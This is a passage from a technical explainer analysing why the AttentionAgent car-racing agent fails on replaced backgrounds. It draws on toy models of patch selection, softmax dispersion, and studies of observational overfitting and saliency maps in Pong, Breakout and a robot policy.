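A car that never moves scores slightly more than −100, because it collects only the points for the ground it starts on. A score of −58 corresponds to 4.2% of the track. We can't tell from the published scores how many episodes ended early, but we can calculate an upper limit on f. That limit is (R + 200) / 1000, which assumes the car leaves the field at the last step of every episode, so that T is close to 1,000 and p = 1.

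| Background | Score | Share of track if every episode ran its full length | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | −58 ± 12 | 4.2% | 14.2% |
| KOF | −81 ± 4 | 1.9% | 11.9% |
| Mt. Fuji | −57 ± 38 | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| Ukiyoe | −107 ± 50 | Impossible (−0.7%) | 9.3% |
| DS | −56 ± 23 | 4.4% | 14.4% |

The calculation doesn't work for Ukiyoe, where the average score was −107. A car that stays on the field cannot score below −100, so in at least some episodes it must have driven far off the track and taken the penalty. The average could come from a car that left early after covering almost none of the track, or from one that covered several per cent of it and left late.

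The simple formula also fails for good drivers. It gives 101.4% for the agent's 914 points on the original track, because the agent completes its lap before the 1,000 steps run out. The formula suits poor drivers that stay on the field until time runs out. The KOF scores look like such a case, because they hardly vary between episodes, and a mix of episodes with and without the 100-point penalty would normally vary much more.

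Even the upper limits are below 15%, so the agent barely drove on any of the five backgrounds. The same conversion applies to newer scores as long as the rules stay the same. Gymnasium's *Car Racing*, the documentation for the maintained version of the game, still lists the 1,000-step limit and the 900-point threshold.

### Learning to drive on noise

Tang and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch on the noisy track. Because training and test conditions were the same, these scores show how well the design can learn from noisy input, not how well it generalises zero-shot. With ten selected patches, the agent averaged 577 points, which is mediocre but enough to get around much of the track.

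It still attended only to the noise. Lowering the number of selected patches, K, might have been expected to force the agent to spend its few choices on the road, but with K = 5 or even fewer it went on selecting noise. Its scores rose with K:

| Selected patches (K) | Score after training on noise | Highest possible share of track if the car stayed on the field |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 | 55% |
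| 10 | 577 ± 243 | 68% |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 | 76% |

In their summary of the work, Tang and Ha explain that the agent seems to estimate where the lane is from the number of selected patches on each side of the screen. When the road bends to the right, the plain grey road covers more of the right half of the picture and leaves less noise there, so fewer of the selected patches fall there. If seven of the ten selected patches are on the left and three on the right, the controller can steer right, even though none of the patches contains any road.

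This strategy may also explain why a larger K helps. The count roughly estimates how the noise is distributed, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. If 60% of the noise lay on the left and the agent picked patches from the noise at random, the share of selected patches on the left would vary from frame to frame with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points for K = 5 and 11 for K = 20. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they report that the policy performs better as K rises to 20 or even 30.

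In *Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022), agents of the same design learned to navigate simulated environments and scored higher with a smaller K. But a smaller K also seemed to tie them more closely to their training environment, and they generalised less well to environments with a different look and layout. Some of the agents selected apples, floor and the vertical edges of corners. A few such patches may be enough to steer by, whereas a single patch of noise carries almost no information about the road.

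Retrained agents with the same architecture can collect hundreds of points on this track, so the −58 does not mean that the noise made the task impossible. Nor do these results show that the architecture cannot attend to the road when the ground is noisy. Evolution may have found the counting strategy first and stayed with it, as Pinto and Tavares observed with other attention strategies.

### The CarRacingExtension tasks

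Tang and Ha released the modified driving games as CarRacingExtension, a set of test tasks for other researchers who study generalisation. It contains six tasks:

| Task | What changes | AttentionAgent's score in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Color | Road and grass each become brighter or darker | 866 |
| Color3 | Red, green and blue shift separately, so the hue changes too | Not reported |
| Bar | Black bars cover the sides of the screen | 900 |
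| Blob | A red blob follows the car | 898 |
| Noise | Random noise replaces the grass | −58 |
| Video | Frames of a video replace the grass | Not reported |

The fake lane is not among them. None of the six tasks changes how the game generates tracks, the car's physics or the reward, so all six are visual shifts, including the two that replace most of the scene.

Color3, the harder of the colour tasks, draws three separate numbers between −0.2 and 0.2 for each surface, so grey asphalt can turn bluish or pink. The grass can still take only 6.4% of all possible colours, because each of its three values covers 0.4 of the full range and 0.4³ = 0.064.

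Each user of the Video task supplies a folder of frames, and the game shows one frame per step, returning to the first after the last. Two research groups can therefore report scores on this task after testing with different videos, one of which may be much more distracting than the other.

The standard game has since gained an option, in version 1 in Gym, that changes the colours of the background and the track at every reset. An agent trained with that option has already seen many colour combinations, so a good score on Color or Color3 would be weaker evidence of generalisation for that agent than for one trained only on green grass.

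## Why does replacing the background defeat the attention module?

AttentionAgent lost 48 points when the game recoloured the road and most of the grass, but its score fell below zero when other images replaced the grass. An explanation has to fit both results. Tang and colleagues observed that the agent selected patches of the noisy background and that the car barely drove, but the steps in between are mostly inferred from the architecture. Two altered versions of the agent, which can still drive on some of the new backgrounds, provide a test of these inferences.

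### Unseen textures can get any score

The attention module computes each patch's key and query directly from the patch's 147 colour values. The key and query each contain four numbers, and each number is a separate weighted sum of those values plus a constant. CMA-ES selected the weights using only the driving scores they produced on the ordinary track. To score well, the module therefore had to rank useful patches above flat grass and flat asphalt, but during training it never had to rank a road edge above a cat.

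It is uncertain what rule the attention module learned. On the training track, the corner markers get the most votes and featureless patches get almost none. Preferring road edges and preferring strong contrast would both produce this ranking, and we can't distinguish them by driving scores on that track.

A made-up edge detector shows how the two rules can give different results. Suppose one number in the key is the sum of the green values of the 21 pixels in a patch's three left columns, minus the sum for the 21 pixels in its three right columns. Grass has a green value of 0.8 and asphalt 0.4. The noise takes any value from 0 to 1, independently for each pixel.

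| Patch | Detector's output |
|---|---|
| Flat grass or flat asphalt | 0 |
| Grass on the left, asphalt on the right | 8.4 |
| White on the left, black on the right | 21 |
| Noise everywhere | 0 on average, standard deviation 1.9 |
| Noise on the left, asphalt on the right | 2.1 on average, standard deviation 1.3 |

A picture with bright and dark areas contains stronger edges than the road does, so this detector would respond more strongly to the picture. Replacing the grass also changes the patches that the agent relied on, because patches on the border of the road are partly grass. The asphalt is unchanged, but the road edge no longer matches the pattern that the detector found in training. When noise replaces the grass, the border's output falls from 8.4 to about 2.1, while the ten highest of 490 pure noise patches all reach about 3.8 or more.

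The same detector gives recoloured grass an output of 0, because recoloured grass is still flat. This would explain why the agent coped with new colours over most of the picture. The evolved weights may differ greatly from this example, but the same problem applies to them. On a flat patch, all 49 values of each colour are equal, so only the sum of the weights for each colour matters. Many different sets of weights therefore give the same output for grass but different outputs for textured patches.

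### The background also votes

Each patch both casts and receives votes, so a new background changes how votes are cast as well as which patches can receive them. If about 490 of the 529 patches show background, they cast 93% of the votes. On the training track, most of these background patches are nearly identical, so they have nearly the same query and cast nearly the same vote. Suppose every patch gives a score of 5 to each of 39 road patches and 0 to each of 490 grass patches. After the softmax, the votes add up to 12.5 for each road patch and 0.08 for each grass patch.

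On a varied background, the voting patches give the same background patch different scores. These differences don't cancel out, because the softmax raises e to the power of each score, so high scores add more to a patch's votes than low scores take away. Suppose one background patch gets +6 from half of the voting patches and −6 from the other half, while all other scores stay the same. Its average score is 0, but it receives about 16 votes. Each road patch, which still gets a 5 from every voting patch, receives about 12.

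This effect follows from the voting rule, but no published measurement shows how much it contributed to the collapse. An experiment could separate it from the change in candidates by letting the background patches compete but not vote.

### Ten slots for 529 patches

The agent keeps only ten patches, so a few background patches with exceptionally high scores are enough to defeat the attention module, even if the road scores higher on average. A toy model shows how few are needed. Suppose all voters agree, so each patch has one score. Every road patch scores 5, and the 490 background patches have random scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

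On average, the highest of 490 such draws lies about 3.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the tenth highest about 2.06. The road therefore loses its first slot at around s = 5 / 3.03 ≈ 1.65 and all ten at around s = 5 / 2.06 ≈ 2.4.

| Spread of background scores, s | Background patches scoring above 5, on average | Road patches left among the ten, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
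| 1.5 | 0.2 | 9.8 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 2.5 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| 3.0 | 23.4 | 0.0 |

Even at s = 2.5, about 98% of the background patches score below the road, but the selection still changes almost completely because it depends on the top 2% of patches. The change is also abrupt, with road patches filling nearly all ten slots at s = 1.5 and almost none at 2.5. The real agent similarly copes with small changes and fails on new backgrounds. This resemblance is not evidence for the model, since nobody has published the spread of scores on any of these backgrounds.

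The number of background patches matters less than the spread of their scores. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard approximation, 2s√(2 log n), for the gap between the highest and lowest of n independent normal scores with standard deviation s. The gap grows in proportion to s but very slowly with n. The approximation is accurate only for very large n. For 490 scores, it puts the highest at 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, while the actual figure is 3.03 on average.

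The model's least realistic assumption is that patch scores are independent, since neighbouring patches overlap and a photograph has large areas of similar content. Suppose instead that the background consists of 49 areas, each with ten patches that share one score. The highest of 49 scores averages 2.24 standard deviations above the mean, so one area outscores the road at about s = 2.2 and its patches fill all ten slots. Something like this may have happened with the cat video, where the agent's attention settled on the cat's white belly.

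The model also understates the agent's difficulty, because it holds the score of road patches at 5. In the edge detector example, the border patches lost three quarters of their output when noise replaced the grass.

### What the controller does with the wrong coordinates

The controller receives only the coordinates of the selected patches, not their contents. A coordinate pair that marked the left edge of the road in training may now mark part of a woodblock print, but the controller receives the same numbers. It follows from this design that the controller cannot detect the error, and so cannot respond by slowing down or using another cue.

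Movement in the background makes the problem worse. The controller's memory lets it track how the patch coordinates change from frame to frame, and on the training track those changes reflect the car's own motion. The noisy background changes completely in every frame, so the selected patches can jump across the screen while the car is still. With the cat video, the car stopped. On the training track, selected patches gather at a bend before the car turns, so a cluster of patches on the cat may have produced much the same input as a sharp bend. This is a guess, as Tang and colleagues don't explain the stop.

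The transferred agent fails because its controller no longer matches what its attention module selects. The controller still uses the coordinates of the selected patches as road edges, although they now mark noise. Losing sight of the road is not enough to cause the failure, because the agents that Tang and colleagues trained from scratch on noise also selected only noise and still covered much of the track, apparently by comparing the numbers of selected patches on the left and right. Their controllers had evolved together with that selection.

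Bad steering then makes the problem worse by taking the car onto the verge, into unfamiliar positions where even selecting the right patches might not produce the right action. Small errors also accumulate over an episode. If the chance of leaving the road for good were 0.1% per step, the car would complete a 900-step lap about 41% of the time. At 1% per step, it would do so about once in 8,500 attempts.

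A low score therefore doesn't show how bad the first few decisions were. Restoring the grass partway through an episode would help to separate the effect of wrong selections from that of the agent's unfamiliar position. If the agent recovered, wrong selections would have been the main problem, and if it didn't, its unfamiliar position would also have contributed.

### Does softmax itself lose focus?

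Some of the theory of attention outside its training range concerns the softmax itself. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove that it cannot stay focused on one item as the number of items grows, provided that the scores stay within fixed limits. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The largest weight any of n items can get is then

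weight ≤ e^δ / n

For a fixed δ, this limit falls towards zero as n grows. An item that scores 5 while all others score 0 gets 91% of the weight among 16 items, 22% among 529 and less than 1% among 16,384. The researchers call this dispersion.

A small network with one attention module was trained to find the largest item in a set of at most 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 70.1% with 512 and 12.4% with 16,384. Lowering the temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, sharpens the attention weights. Doing this during testing raised accuracy at 512 items only to 72.5%.

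The theorem explains AttentionAgent's collapse only indirectly. The agent has 529 patches on every background, so n never changes. The softmax also preserves the order of the scores within each patch's vote, and the agent uses only the final ranking. But the patches still compete for a fixed total of attention, as in the theorem. A flat background contributes hundreds of low scores, while a varied one contributes some high scores, which draw attention away from other patches much as adding more patches would.

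In the toy model, a soft attention module would also degrade, but more gradually. If we use the average total for the background, the road's combined share of the weight falls from 92% on flat grass to about 62% at s = 2 and 34% at s = 2.5. At s = 2.5, hard selection keeps fewer than one in ten road patches.

Later work has found ways to avoid dispersion. Vasylenko and colleagues replace the softmax with entmax, a function that gives a weight of exactly zero to any item whose score falls below a threshold. A version that adjusts its sharpness to input length reached 95.3% accuracy on a recall task with about 65,000 items after training on inputs of 64 items. *DashAttention* (2026) notes that applying the softmax only to the k highest scores also avoids dispersion.

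These remedies remove low-scoring items, while AttentionAgent's problem is irrelevant items that score high. Veličković and colleagues make a related point about hard attention, the limit of zero temperature. It guarantees a sharp choice, but in a trained network the wrong item may have the highest score, and sharpening then makes the result worse. They also prove that δ is at most a product of the sizes of the learned weights and the inputs. A network that attends sharply must therefore have large weights, which they argue make the wrong item more likely to get the highest score.

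*SSA* (2025) describes the opposite failure, in which attention collapses onto whichever input has the largest magnitude, relevant or not. Magnitude can't explain the result with noise, because a grass patch has a magnitude of 6.9 and a noise patch about 7.0, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared colour values. The two patches differ in pattern. A pure white patch, however, reaches 12.1, the highest possible value. The agent had also learned to favour red and white corner markers, so the cat's white belly could have drawn attention because of its magnitude or because it resembled a marker, and one video isn't enough evidence to tell which.

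### AttentionNeuron: changing what enters the vote

If the problem starts with the scores, an agent that processes the image differently before the vote should do better, even with the same voting and the same kind of controller. Tang and Ha built such an agent by adding a layer, AttentionNeuron, in front of AttentionAgent's policy network. The layer is permutation-invariant, which means that shuffling its inputs doesn't change its output.

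At each step, the layer works as follows:

1. It converts the last four frames to greyscale and cuts them into 256 patches of 6 × 6 pixels, which do not overlap.
2. For each patch, it computes a key from the differences between successive frames and the agent's previous action, and a value from the grey levels themselves.
3. It compares the keys with 1,024 queries that do not depend on the picture, and uses the resulting weights to mix the values into 1,024 codes of 16 numbers each.
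4. It arranges the codes in a 32 × 32 grid. AttentionAgent's voting then treats each code as a patch and selects ten.

Each code is a weighted sum over all the patches, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The design therefore guarantees invariance to patch order, and the module does not have to learn it from shuffled pictures. For the same reason, a code's place in the grid does not correspond to a place on the screen. The controller receives only which codes were selected, so any information about the road's position must be contained in that selection.

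Several features of the layer partly protect it against a changed background. Greyscale removes colour. Tang and Ha also apply layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread, so a patch gains less from being bright or high in contrast. Subtracting successive frames cancels anything that stays fixed on the screen, but not a background that scrolls with the ground. The queries don't depend on the image, so background patches can't influence how this first layer scores other patches, though they still compete with them for weight.

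Tang and Ha highlighted the patches where the codes concentrate, usually 10 to 20 different patches per step. They report that these patches lie along the borders of the road, and show an example on an unseen background. They suspect that the layer has learned to remove information irrelevant to the task. Because the design changes so much at once, we cannot tell from the experiment which change mattered.

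On the original track, the agent with this layer scored 801, compared with 901 for AttentionAgent. Tang and Ha expected some loss because the agent needs time at the start of each episode to work out what each input is. The keys also made the car swerve from side to side on straight roads, possibly because steering made the frames differ and so produced more informative keys. Tang and Ha reduced the swerving by averaging the codes over time.

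Some of the lost score may be recoverable. In *Optimizing Sensory Neurons*, Muzaffar, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) apply a nonlinear function to the keys and keep the rest of the design. After 800 generations, their agent scored 827, compared with 383 for the original design in their runs. They do not report scores on replaced backgrounds, so their result does not show whether the change helps the agent handle them.

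### NetRand: training on scrambled colours

The other altered agent keeps AttentionAgent's design but varies its training pictures. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) introduced this method, NetRand, in *Network Randomization*. Before a picture reaches the policy, a small filter replaces each pixel with a randomly weighted sum of the colours in the 3 × 3 neighbourhood around it. Drawing new weights at every training iteration changes colours and contrasts but keeps the layout of the scene.

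During training, the policy receives the original picture in 10% of cases, because training only on filtered pictures can be too hard. An extra term in the training objective penalises differences between the network's internal responses to the filtered and original pictures. During testing, the policy averages its decisions over ten random filters.

Lee and colleagues trained agents on one level of the platform game CoinRun with a single background. On unseen backgrounds, an ordinary PPO agent succeeded in 34.6% of episodes and one with NetRand in 78.1%. An agent trained with random changes to brightness, contrast and saturation, a more common technique, succeeded in 43.1%.

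They also used entropy to measure how widely the network's activity, weighted by its influence on the decision, spread across the picture. Higher entropy means a wider spread. On new backgrounds it rose from 2.77 to 3.54 for the ordinary agent, but only from 2.28 to 2.44 with NetRand. With natural logarithms, that is like an even spread growing from about 16 locations to 34 for the ordinary agent, and from about 10 to 11 or 12 with NetRand. These agents have no attention module, and a concentrated map can still focus on the wrong thing. But the result shows that random filters can make a policy's response to a scene more stable.

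NetRand has a weakness when colour matters to the task. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent that must collect some objects and avoid others of the same shape but a different colour. The method still worked in their test with gold and silver coins, because the agent could also tell the coins apart by location.

Tang and Ha trained NetRand on CarRacing by itself and as an input layer for AttentionAgent. On the original track, the combination scored 885, 16 points less than AttentionAgent alone, and NetRand alone scored 480. Random filters therefore made the game much harder to learn for a policy without AttentionAgent's selection.

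### An uneven rescue

Tang and Ha tested all these agents without further training on the four image backgrounds where plain AttentionAgent had scored below zero. The table gives averages and standard deviations over 100 episodes:

| Agent | Original track | KOF | Mt. Fuji | Ukiyoe | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetRand alone | 480 ± 144 | 20 ± 84 | 356 ± 159 | 533 ± 111 | −27 ± 34 |
| NetRand with AttentionAgent | 885 ± 64 | −51 ± 14 | 709 ± 94 | 656 ± 131 | 122 ± 134 |
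| AttentionNeuron with AttentionAgent | 801 ± 147 | 646 ± 189 | 503 ± 152 | 661 ± 140 | 171 ± 146 |

The results for Mt. Fuji and Ukiyoe are the best evidence that this architecture can avoid the collapse. AttentionAgent combined with NetRand still ranks patches by votes, keeps the top ten and discards the rest, yet it scores 709 on Mt. Fuji and 656 on Ukiyoe. Hard selection can therefore work on a new background if training has forced the ranking to hold under many different appearances. Plain AttentionAgent was trained on green grass, which did not force its ranking to hold when the appearance changed.

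The experiment doesn't show whether better patch selection alone explains the improvement. In both altered agents, the controller evolved together with the new input, so it may also have learned to tolerate a few wrong coordinates. For the NetRand combination, Tang and Ha's paper gives scores but no pictures of the selected patches. Pictures would show whether the agent had kept its attention on the road or had learned to drive with some of its attention elsewhere.

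The two methods differ most clearly on KOF, where AttentionNeuron scores 646 and the NetRand combination −51, so the problem lies in how the second agent processes the image. One possible reason is that NetRand's filters turn any flat area into another flat area, since every 3 × 3 neighbourhood in it is the same. Apart from the edges of the lighter squares in the grass, the agent never sees a textured background during training. The filters prepare it for new colours and contrasts, but how it would score on many textures is unknown. This lack of textured training images would fit the failure on KOF, but the same agent succeeds on two other images, and nobody has measured which properties of the images make the difference.

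AttentionNeuron is not consistently the stronger method. On Mt. Fuji it scores 206 points less than the NetRand combination, far more than variation between episodes would explain. On Ukiyoe the two are practically equal. The standard deviations measure variation between episodes, not between separately trained agents, so another training run of either method might produce a different pattern. Even so, a method's success on one new background is evidently a poor guide to its success on the next. The uneven scores fit better with the idea that particular textures defeat particular ways of scoring patches than with the idea that novelty itself causes the failure, in which case each method should do about equally well on all four images.

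No agent in the experiment scored above 171 on DS. The image may contain patches that all of these designs rank above the road, or it may make the road hard for any policy to detect. Training an agent directly on DS would help distinguish the two, because a high score would prove that the image contains enough information to drive.

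## Would a policy without attention have failed too?

Policies without an attention module also do badly when a game changes its appearance. In the 2020 colour test, PPO and the world models lost far more points than AttentionAgent. Lee and colleagues' PPO agent failed most of its CoinRun episodes on unfamiliar backgrounds. Like AttentionAgent, these agents learned from pixels in a game that always looked much the same. So part of AttentionAgent's collapse probably has nothing to do with attention.

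### One game behind many renderers

An agent can learn to rely on parts of the image that don't affect how the game works. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) call this observational overfitting in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 47 levels of the platform game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding it for moving right. They then computed a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each part of an image influences a trained network's output. The map highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer advances as Sonic does, and the clouds move backwards as he moves forwards, so both indicate his progress.

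Song and colleagues tested this interpretation. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached a training reward of 5,000, the reward at which they had stopped training the ordinary agent. When they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average score on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one convolutional network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40.

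They model the situation as one hidden process that many renderers can display. On level θ, the agent sees

o = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

Here f(s) contains the useful features, such as Sonic and the monsters, which have the same form on every level. The decorative features g_θ(s) differ between levels, and h combines the two into a picture. The dynamics and rewards never change, so moving to a new θ changes only the picture.

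The decorative features also depend on the state s, so within one level the position of a cloud can guide the policy as well as Sonic's position does. The reward depends only on what happens in the game, so it is the same whichever cue the policy uses. Training on many levels helps because a rule based on decoration then fails on some of them. In CarRacing, AttentionAgent drove on thousands of different tracks, but the game drew them all in the same style, which counts as a single θ in this model.

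### Half the steering comes from the decoration

Song and colleagues studied the problem in its simplest form with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem. The state is a list of numbers, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost grows with the squares of both. The agent observes two transformed copies of the state, W_c s and W_θ s. The matrix W_c is the same on every level, while W_θ is drawn at random for each level. Multiplying either copy by the transpose of its matrix recovers s, so neither copy loses information.

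Suppose the best action is P s for some matrix P. On a single level θ, the following policy is then optimal for every value of α:

a = α P W_cᵀ (W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ (W_θ s)

The two terms always add up to P s. On a new level, W_θᵀ no longer undoes the transformation, so the policy is sure to work only when α = 1, where it ignores the decorative copy.

Suppose each copy is a single number. Let s be a car's distance from the centre of the road and −s the best steering action. The policy steers by −(w₁u + w₂d), where u is the useful copy and d is the decorative one. On the training level, u and d both equal s, so the policy steers perfectly whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent updates them identically because their inputs are identical, and both end at 0.5. On a test level where u is still s but d = −s, the two terms cancel and the car does not steer. Setting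 w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 would have worked on both levels.

For a one-step version of the regulator, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent from random starting weights cannot remove the decorative part, which guarantees a generalisation gap. In experiments on the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative inputs. Adding more linear layers reduced the gap, even though they do not let a network represent any new policies. The architecture can therefore influence which of many equally rewarded solutions training finds.

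They also tested whether attention helps a policy generalise. They trained 16 networks on 100 levels of CoinRun, which vary in both layout and appearance. A network that applied attention directly to the pixels of a 32 × 32 picture scored 9.0 in training but only 2.5 in testing, the lowest test score. The best convolutional network scored 10.0 and 6.5. Attention over single pixels differs a lot from AttentionAgent's vote among patches, so the result is weak evidence about that design, but it does show that attention alone doesn't protect a policy from overfitting.

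### How far does an altered image move the policy?

A policy that uses decoration loses little performance if altering the image barely changes the policy's internal representation of it. *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound on the generalisation gap from this idea. An encoder φ turns an image o into a list of numbers, from which the policy computes an action. Let o′ be an altered image of the same state, and let ρ be an upper limit, over all states, on the distance between φ(o) and φ(o′).

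The derivation assumes that the reward, policy and dynamics are Lipschitz, which means that a change in the input changes the output by at most a fixed multiple. Let L_π be this multiple for the policy and L_r the multiple for the reward's response to the action. If the dynamics and starting states stay the same, then over T + 1 steps

|gap| ≤ L_r · L_π · ρ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

The altered image changes the representation by at most ρ, which changes the action by at most L_π ρ and each reward by at most L_r L_π ρ. Adding up the discounted rewards over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99 multiplies this bound by about 100. With L_r = 1, L_π = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the gap in total discounted reward is therefore at most 20 points. The full bound also has terms for altered dynamics, altered starting states and a limited number of training episodes.

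Lyu and colleagues conclude that reducing the representation distance ρ is the most important way to reduce the gap, because ρ is the only quantity in the bound that a designer can control. They did not measure the terms and find the ρ term to be the largest. They also acknowledge that the theory fails if the dynamics can change abruptly without limit.

A more serious limitation for driving is that the derivation compares rewards for clean and altered images along the same sequence of states, when in reality a wrong action leads to a different state. In a game that rewards only the car's position, steering has no immediate effect on the reward, so L_r and the bound are both zero, yet a car that steers wrongly soon stops earning points. The method that Lyu and colleagues use for altered dynamics could fix this, because a wrong action displaces the next state much as altered dynamics would.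 But the bound would become far looser. If each displacement could grow by 1% per step, it could become more than 7,000 times larger over 900 steps.

The experiments compared six training methods, none of which relies on an attention module, on the DeepMind Control Generalization Benchmark. In this benchmark, simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker appear with altered colours or backgrounds. For each method, the researchers recorded episodes in the clean environment, changed the colours or backgrounds in the recordings, and measured how much the representations and actions changed. DrQ, which uses simple data augmentation and often fails on unseen scenes, generally had the largest changes. The methods that generalise best mostly had small ones.

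There were exceptions on two settings of a task in which the walker only has to stand, where DrQ had a smaller representation distance than two stronger methods but its actions changed more. Distances in different networks are hard to compare, since multiplying all of an encoder's outputs by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten gives the same policy with ten times the distance. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest that the change in the action may be the better measure. Measuring it requires examples of the altered images, though, so researchers can't use it to predict failures on backgrounds they haven't thought to test.

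### A reassuring map of Pong

Attention and saliency maps seem to offer an earlier warning, because they can reveal a dependence on the wrong object before anyone alters the scene. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary convolutional agents on Atari Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. The agents' saliency maps, called importance maps in the paper, highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a sensible player would also watch.

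They then made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played. The agents' scores fell to the level of random play, even though the ball and their own paddle were still visible.

The explanation came from a more transparent agent, which receives a list of objects and their positions, computes relations such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree that a person can read. In Delfosse and colleagues' example, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball's height with a small delay, so the correlation between the height of its paddle and that of the ball is above 99%, and an agent can return the ball by copying the opponent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable cue.

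This agent also failed when the opponent was invisible. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the agent's list of objects and retrained the agent, it learned to play both versions of the game. The test was therefore fair, because the task could be solved without seeing the opponent.

The evidence that convolutional agents use this shortcut is less direct, because nobody can read their rule from a tree. A missing paddle might confuse a network for some other reason. In a second variant, the opponent stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance, which makes another reason less likely. Unlike the invisible paddle, this variant changes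 the dynamics, but a motionless opponent should be easier to beat.

Others had suspected this shortcut earlier. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) compares agents trained against two opponents, one that always tracks the ball and one that moves randomly while the ball is travelling away from it. Agents trained against the constant tracker won more convincingly, but the paper describes them as unsuitable for playing against people because they probably used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

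The maps could not expose the shortcut because they show which objects influence an action but not how. A good player also watches the opponent's paddle, to aim away from it. Maps of the same game can also differ considerably. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), as the ball approached, the map for a strong Pong agent showed little besides the agent's own paddle, not even the ball. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to demonstrate such a shortcut in a neural network.

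### Attention and robustness in Breakout

Researchers rarely carry out that check. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 finding by Atrey, Clary and Jensen that only 7% of the claims drawn from saliency maps had experimental support. The 2025 study combines saliency maps with a behavioural test. What it calls attention comes from saliency maps of ordinary networks without an attention module.

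They computed saliency maps for a fixed set of 50 images and added up the saliency on each kind of object. Repeating this throughout training showed how the agent's attention shifted between objects. They did this for four learning algorithms with the same network architecture, training ten agents with each.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Early in training, before their scores improved noticeably, all four algorithms shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and paddle. DQN and QR-DQN, which learn to predict the future reward of each action, later shifted back to the bricks and gave them about 60% of their attention. A2C and PPO, which adjust the policy directly, gave the bricks about 20%.

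Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward, while A2C and PPO were almost unaffected. As a control, the researchers recoloured the wall above the bricks and the score display, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the agents. QR-DQN is the most informative case because its attention hinted at the weakness even though it scored about 400 on the normal game, the same as A2C and PPO.

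Three other ways of computing saliency also showed the heavy focus on bricks. But the robustness test covers only one game, and the four algorithms form only two groups, which differ in much more than their attention. For example, DQN and QR-DQN learn from a stored buffer of past experience. Beylier and colleagues found that this partly explains the two algorithms' focus on the bricks, but it might also make them fragile for other reasons. The researchers leave predicting robustness from attention to future work.

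The Pong and Breakout results are compatible. In Breakout, heavy attention to an object was associated with failure when that object changed. In Pong, the map also correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the agent would fail without it. For AttentionAgent, a map of the training track could at most have shown that the agent depended on road edges and corner markers, not which unseen patches would outrank them.

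### Giving a fragile policy a robust policy's attention

If attention causes robustness, changing a fragile policy's attention should make it more robust. Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Blackout vs. Freeze* with π0.5, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm using a scene camera and a wrist camera. When the scene camera went black, the policy's success rate on a set of simulated tasks fell from over 90% to 22.0%. They trained another version with the scene camera black in 20% of the training samples, and it succeeded in 94.7% of episodes under the same fault. It also gave more attention to the wrist camera.

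They then adjusted the fragile policy's attention without retraining it. Three groups of tokens were involved, representing the scene camera, the wrist camera and the robot's own state (the position and orientation of its gripper and the positions of its two fingers). Before each softmax, they added a number g to the scores of all tokens in a group, which multiplies their weights by e^g before the softmax rescales them. They chose g for each group so that the three groups' relative shares of attention matched those of the robust policy to within 1%.

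The success rate rose only from 22.0% to 26.7%. This increase is about 6% of the difference between the two policies and could be due to chance. When the wrist camera was blacked out, the same adjustment raised success from 21.3% to 22.7%, compared with 72.7% for a policy trained on that fault.

In a separate experiment, they copied parts of the robust policy into the fragile one:

| Part copied from the robust policy | Success with the scene camera black |
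|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Vision encoder and the layer that connects it to the backbone | 38.0% |
| Module that produces the actions | 26.0% |
| Vision-language backbone | 90.0% |
| All parts | 94.7% |

Most of the robustness therefore comes from changes in the backbone, the large transformer that combines images and instructions. Attention could still be part of the cause, because the backbone contains attention layers. The adjustment matched only the total share of attention each group received, not which tokens within a camera image receive attention or what the network does with their content. Suh and colleagues note that the experiment does not rule out a role for the full attention pattern.

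The experiment shows that, for this policy and these faults, the shift in group shares is not enough to make the policy robust. The shift may be a by-product of training, or it may help only together with other changes. Imposing the fragile policy's shares on the robust one would test whether the shift is necessary. A black camera image also differs from a new background, because it removes information without adding misleading patches.

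### What hard selection and bare coordinates add

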